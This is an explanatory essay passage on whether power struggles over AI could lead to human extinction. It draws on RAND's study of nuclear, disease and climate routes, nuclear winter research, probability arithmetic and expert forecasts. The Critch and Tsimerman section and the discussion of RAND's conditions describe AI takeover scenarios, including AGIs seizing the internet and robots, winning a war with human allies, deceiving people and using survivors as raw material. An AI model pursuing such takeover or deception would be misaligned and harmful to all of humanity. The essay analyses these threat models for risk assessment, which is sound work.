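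*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that an argument for extinction must show that something harmful would start, spread across the world and defeat every attempt to stop it, and that the survivors would be unable to adapt or recover. People live in widely separated places and very different conditions, so a disaster that empties a city may not reach a remote island. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI could shut down a country's electricity would be little evidence of what would happen to people who have never relied on it.

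### Five stories about the end of humanity

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and illustrates each with a story. It classifies them by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The killer need not have wanted everyone dead. For example, if a government attacks an enemy's army and the war kills nearly everyone in the world, the paper counts this as intentional killing by a state.

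| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over work and politics. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. |
| States | Countries let AI command millions of drones under fixed orders to retaliate. Small border violations grow into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff. |
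| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity to end rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out. |
| AI | Two AGIs seize the internet and many robots, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the remaining people as raw material. |

The stories about states and institutions describe power struggles throughout. In the first, robots make countries self-sufficient, so each has less to lose by quarrelling with its trading partners. In the second, employees become more loyal to the company that protects them than to their country. The company attacks a foreign state without permission, its own government sends in troops, and companies elsewhere revolt.

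A power struggle could also lead to the scenario in which AI intends to kill, since the AGIs in that scenario win partly because many people choose to join the stronger side. The scenario in which nobody intends to kill involves competition but no war. Power struggles are least relevant to the scenario in which some people want humanity to end, although a struggle might spread the AI those people would need.

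Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possibilities and give no probabilities. They explain how the last survivors die only in the story about AI. The war between states kills "almost all humans" and the company's disease kills "most humans", so either could leave millions alive. The two stories that best fit the power-struggle argument may therefore not end in extinction.

### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter planet

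RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that he and his colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

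Researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone. Even if AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team was less sure about disease. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an attacker would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

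Changing the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the regions near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Somebody would have to produce them on purpose and hide this from international monitors. It was unclear to the team how AI would help.

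These findings make the fifth premise harder to defend. Nuclear war seems the most likely disaster to result from a struggle between great powers, and RAND expects it to leave survivors. Extreme heating might leave none, but a government fighting for power would gain nothing from a planet where its own people could not live.

RAND concluded that to wipe out humanity, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary machinery, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep working after the people who maintained it had died. An AI that obeys a ruler does not meet the first condition unless the ruler wants everyone dead. Otherwise, obedient AI could cause extinction only by a route outside the three cases RAND studied, or through a combination of disasters that nobody planned as a whole.

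The report also considers combinations of methods. A disease would not have to be as deadly if other weapons killed the people it spared, and a small surviving population might not survive the next natural disaster. But even with several methods, the report found extinction plausible only if someone was deliberately trying to cause it.

### Who would survive a nuclear war?

Earlier studies suggest that a nuclear war could kill tens to hundreds of millions of people directly, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). Many more could starve. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities could send smoke into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the clouds, where no rain falls to wash it out. The smoke would stay up for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall would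 drop, and crops would fail.

*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review, reports estimates by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. Even if Xia and colleagues are right, up to about 3 billion people would survive the larger war.

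Other effects of nuclear war add much less to the death toll. Damage to the ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light, and the 2026 study estimates that this would cause over 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths in some cases. In one scenario, its estimate for the next hundred years drops from about 17,000 deaths to 1,100 when it accounts for famine, because so many people would starve before they could develop cancer.

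Some researchers have worked out how survivors might feed themselves. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers New Zealand, which is far from the northern cities that would burn. It assumes all foreign trade stops and ignores stored food awaiting export, mostly dairy products and frozen meat. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper air. According to the paper, nobody has ever measured a nuclear winter, and much would depend on how well industry, trade and international relations held up.

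Such plans could fail to save most people and still prevent extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If so, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in two million to make recovery doubtful, though the survivors would need to find one another.

Suppose a hundred isolated communities survive the first few years, and each has a 95 per cent chance of dying out later. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.6 per cent. If the same failed harvests threaten all of them at once, that chance could be as high as 95 per cent. A long disaster that affects the whole planet is therefore much more likely to cause extinction than separate local disasters that kill the same number of people.

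Future nuclear arsenals could also be more dangerous than today's. Edward Geist of RAND told a panel that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, The Debrief reports. But he added that a country that really wanted to could apparently build an arsenal that might, through fallout and other effects. The world had over 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s, nearly six times as many as now. A struggle over AGI could start another build-up, and automated factories might make it cheaper.

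According to the review, a nuclear war would also leave people less able to deal with other threats, such as an approaching asteroid, but extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely. Survivors would probably have more to fear from another war, or from weapons left over from the first.

### Why would anyone who wanted power kill everyone?

People who fight for power usually want someone left to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND by the Existential Risk Observatory, uses this example to argue that an AI could take control without killing many people, then kill the rest by any means and at any speed. RAND had asked how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, but the reply argues that an AI would only need to win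 first, which is easier.

If the conqueror is human, the same example suggests that most people would survive. Germany wanted Dutch factories and farms to keep working. Conquerors do commit mass murder, and the Nazis killed about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. But the Nazis chose their victims, and they did not want to kill themselves, their families or their supporters. Even the cruellest ruler has the same reason not to kill everyone.

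Extinction might still happen by accident. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen that way, but the study covered only three known kinds of threat, and the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI would not have to limit itself to them. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that technologies not yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. AGI could speed up their invention, and a government that feared defeat might use a new weapon before it understood the effects.

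Scientists sometimes check such dangers in advance. When people worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, published estimates put the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million, but rivals at war might skip the calculation. This is the best reason to think that a struggle between people who want to live could kill them all, but it depends on a weapon that nobody can describe. One reader of the Observatory's reply complained that it gave no concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone.

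A war could also escalate further than anyone intended. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, leaders show strength by programming their drones to attack anyone who crosses a "red line". Each automatic counterattack then crosses another line. Leaders who want to end the fighting find it hard to stop, and stopping also makes them look weak to their own people.

For such a war to kill everyone, the machines would have to go on fighting after most people had died. That would require automated mines, power stations and factories, as well as AI that can command drones. RAND researchers expect that if enough people died today, the systems AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. Expert-level AGI would not change this by itself, because drones could continue a war without people only after robots had taken over a great deal of physical work.

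A weaker state might also threaten everyone to protect itself. If a rival's missile defences could stop all its bombs, it might want a weapon that did not have to reach the rival, such as one that would spread deadly fallout around the world. It would hope never to use the weapon, but if it had made retaliation automatic, a false alarm could set it off. The state would not need to threaten the whole world, though, if Fearon is right that even a weak state can get a few bombs past a strong defence.

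Finally, the winner might not need people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the AGIs entertain the survivors of the war for a time while building robots that can do everything people do. The AGIs then take apart living things, including humans, for materials and fuel. But those AGIs pursue their own aims, so this path to extinction depends on misalignment as well as rivalry.

A human ruler who let the population starve would presumably still keep relatives and friends alive, as rulers do after a coup, but a group of a few hundred might die out later. Even then, humanity would go extinct only if the ruler had also stopped anyone else from surviving elsewhere.

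### Multiplying the premises

If each of the five premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the overall probability of extinction is about 3 per cent, and at 80 per cent each it is 33 per cent. Using the same figure for every premise obscures how much the result depends on the last one, that the struggle would kill everyone. If the first four each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance of a struggle that nobody can stop is 41 per cent. The overall probability is then 20 per cent if such a struggle has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but only 2 per cent if that chance is 5 per cent.

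The premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give a badly wrong answer if each was judged without assuming the earlier ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to transform war and industry or to be an ordinary technology, and each of five premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true in the first case and a 10 per cent chance in the second. Each premise then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the five gives about 3 per cent. The correct answer is about 30 per cent, because the premises tend to be true together.

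Dependence can also reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a struggle would kill everyone. Leaders can partly tell whether it would, so they fight 20 per cent of the time when it would and 80 per cent of the time when it would not. The overall chance of a struggle is then also 50 per cent, and multiplying the two chances gives a 25 per cent risk of extinction. The true risk is 10 per cent, because leaders fight less often when a struggle would kill everyone.

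The number of premises can also mislead people. If someone split the same argument into ten steps and gave each an 80 per cent chance, the answer would fall from 33 per cent to 11, even though the actual risk would be the same. Each smaller step should have received a higher probability, but people who feel moderately unsure about everything may not make that adjustment.

The probability of extinction through this five-step struggle is a lower bound on the total risk from AI, because AI could cause extinction in other ways. A lone developer might lose control of a misaligned AI, a small group might use AI to carry out an attack, or rivals might fight over a system that falls short of AGI. If the five-step struggle had a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the other routes had an independent 10 per cent chance, the total would be 12.7 per cent.

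### What experts and forecasters believe

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers drew wide attention to the possibility of extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at "greater than 10%". The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports both statements. The newspaper's summary of the article changes Hubinger's period to "this decade", which would be much shorter.

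These are personal judgements about AI as a whole, and neither is an estimate of the danger from power struggles. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that experts generally fear either that people will turn AI into a weapon or that they will lose control of it. According to the article, the Anthropic researchers' warnings are about rogue superintelligence. If so, presumably most of Hubinger's figure comes from loss of control and only a small part from a struggle over obedient AI.

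Some researchers are even more pessimistic. One who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* said in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that humanity's complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". This too is a personal judgement, and it covers both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control.

Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six from all causes, including a one in ten chance from unaligned AI. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad. A 2008 survey asked specialists in global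 catastrophes about extinction from any cause.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Coming century | About 10% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction from AI, or an equally bad outcome | Not stated in the review | 38–51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance |
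| Survey of catastrophe specialists, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | Before 2100 | 19% |
| Forecasts that Vermeer describes | Extinction from AI | Before 2100 | Often 0–10% |

The period makes a large difference. A 10 per cent risk in each of ten decades would give a 65 per cent risk over a century, so Hubinger's figure could imply far more danger than Ord's. But Hubinger may think most of the danger is in the next few years, which would bring the two figures closer.

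Many AI researchers in the survey feared a terrible outcome, though about half or more of the respondents gave it less than a 10 per cent chance. They know the technology, but few of them are likely to be experts on nuclear winter, infectious disease or how small populations survive, the subjects that matter most to the fifth premise. The question also combined extinction with other outcomes, so a respondent who feared permanent tyranny could have given a high figure while expecting people to survive.

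*Extinction of the human species* describes such estimates as partly guesswork. Human extinction has never happened, some of the possible causes are entirely new, and several could interact in ways that are hard to predict. Ord offers his numbers as the right order of magnitude, not as precise probabilities. Critics have argued that his figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. He puts the pandemic risk at about 1 in 30 in the coming century, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the chance of extinction caused mainly by an engineered disease "extremely low", though they do not rule it out.

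Past epidemics give some support to the lower estimates. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. According to one estimate, epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas, but some survived. However, these diseases arose naturally, and nobody was trying to infect everyone.

The *Los Angeles Times* also reports the views of optimists, who point out that people dealt with earlier threats, such as the Y2K computer bug, by finding and fixing the problems. They expect people to monitor AI closely enough to prevent disaster, and they think even a very strong AI would need human help to build and control things in the physical world. Some cynics add that big AI companies talk about danger because they want regulation that would hamper new competitors.

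The good record on past threats is some evidence of safety, but it would look the same whether people had been careful or lucky, because nobody would be alive to record a failure. It also includes few contests in which rivals had strong reasons not to fix the problem. The optimists' point about physical work is more convincing for now, but it will weaken as robots improve. A company may gain from talking about danger, as the cynics say, but that does little to explain why an employee would resign.

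Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should first deal with more urgent harms from AI. Someone could accept this priority without thinking extinction impossible. A 1 per cent chance that 8.3 billion people will die equals 83 million expected deaths, so even a low probability does not settle what should come first. The answer also depends heavily on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

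Vermeer thinks it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone, but he opposes stopping its development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for new diseases and investing in AI safety. The first three measures would make the fifth premise less likely even if governments failed to prevent a struggle.

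### Can anyone test the claim?

Nobody should run an experiment to find out whether AI would kill everyone, unless they are already confident that it would not. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) add that even indirect evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real. They therefore ask whether theory could answer the question instead.

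Kovarik and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. For example, a school under pressure to raise its test scores may teach pupils to pass the test and little else. They consider an extreme version, in which almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough AI pursued it to the limit. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test the usual argument for this claim, but take no position on whether the claim is true.

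They compare this to the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that claim. Similarly, a model of AI and extinction must let the AI take apart almost anything around it, include outcomes that represent the end of humanity, and give the AI some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through people. It also can't give the AI two actions called "help" and "harm", because that would assume what the model is supposed to explain.

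For a rigorous proof, experts would also need to work out the AI's best strategy in the model. They can do this in simple games, but those leave out most of what matters in the real world, which is far too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the forces that might cause extinction could be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

Models of power struggles can't establish how likely a disaster is to kill everyone. Armstrong's model of an AI race can show why rivals might accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster, but not whether that disaster would kill a thousand people or everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, the payoff when both sides race may represent extinction, but only because the modeller has assumed it does.

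Researchers can investigate parts of the fifth premise without any of these dangers. They can study how much smoke rises from large fires, which crops survive frost, and how long an isolated community could manage without imports. RAND's hypothesis was testable in another way, since a single convincing scenario would refute it. The team thought the production of greenhouse gases might be one.

But if the team had found none, that wouldn't have shown extinction was impossible, since three people could easily overlook something a superintelligence would think of. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this criticism, and concedes that its own scenario of AI taking control is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. Studying known weapons can't refute an argument based on weapons nobody has thought of yet, but that argument also gives no reason to prefer a probability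 of 10 per cent to one of 0.1 per cent.
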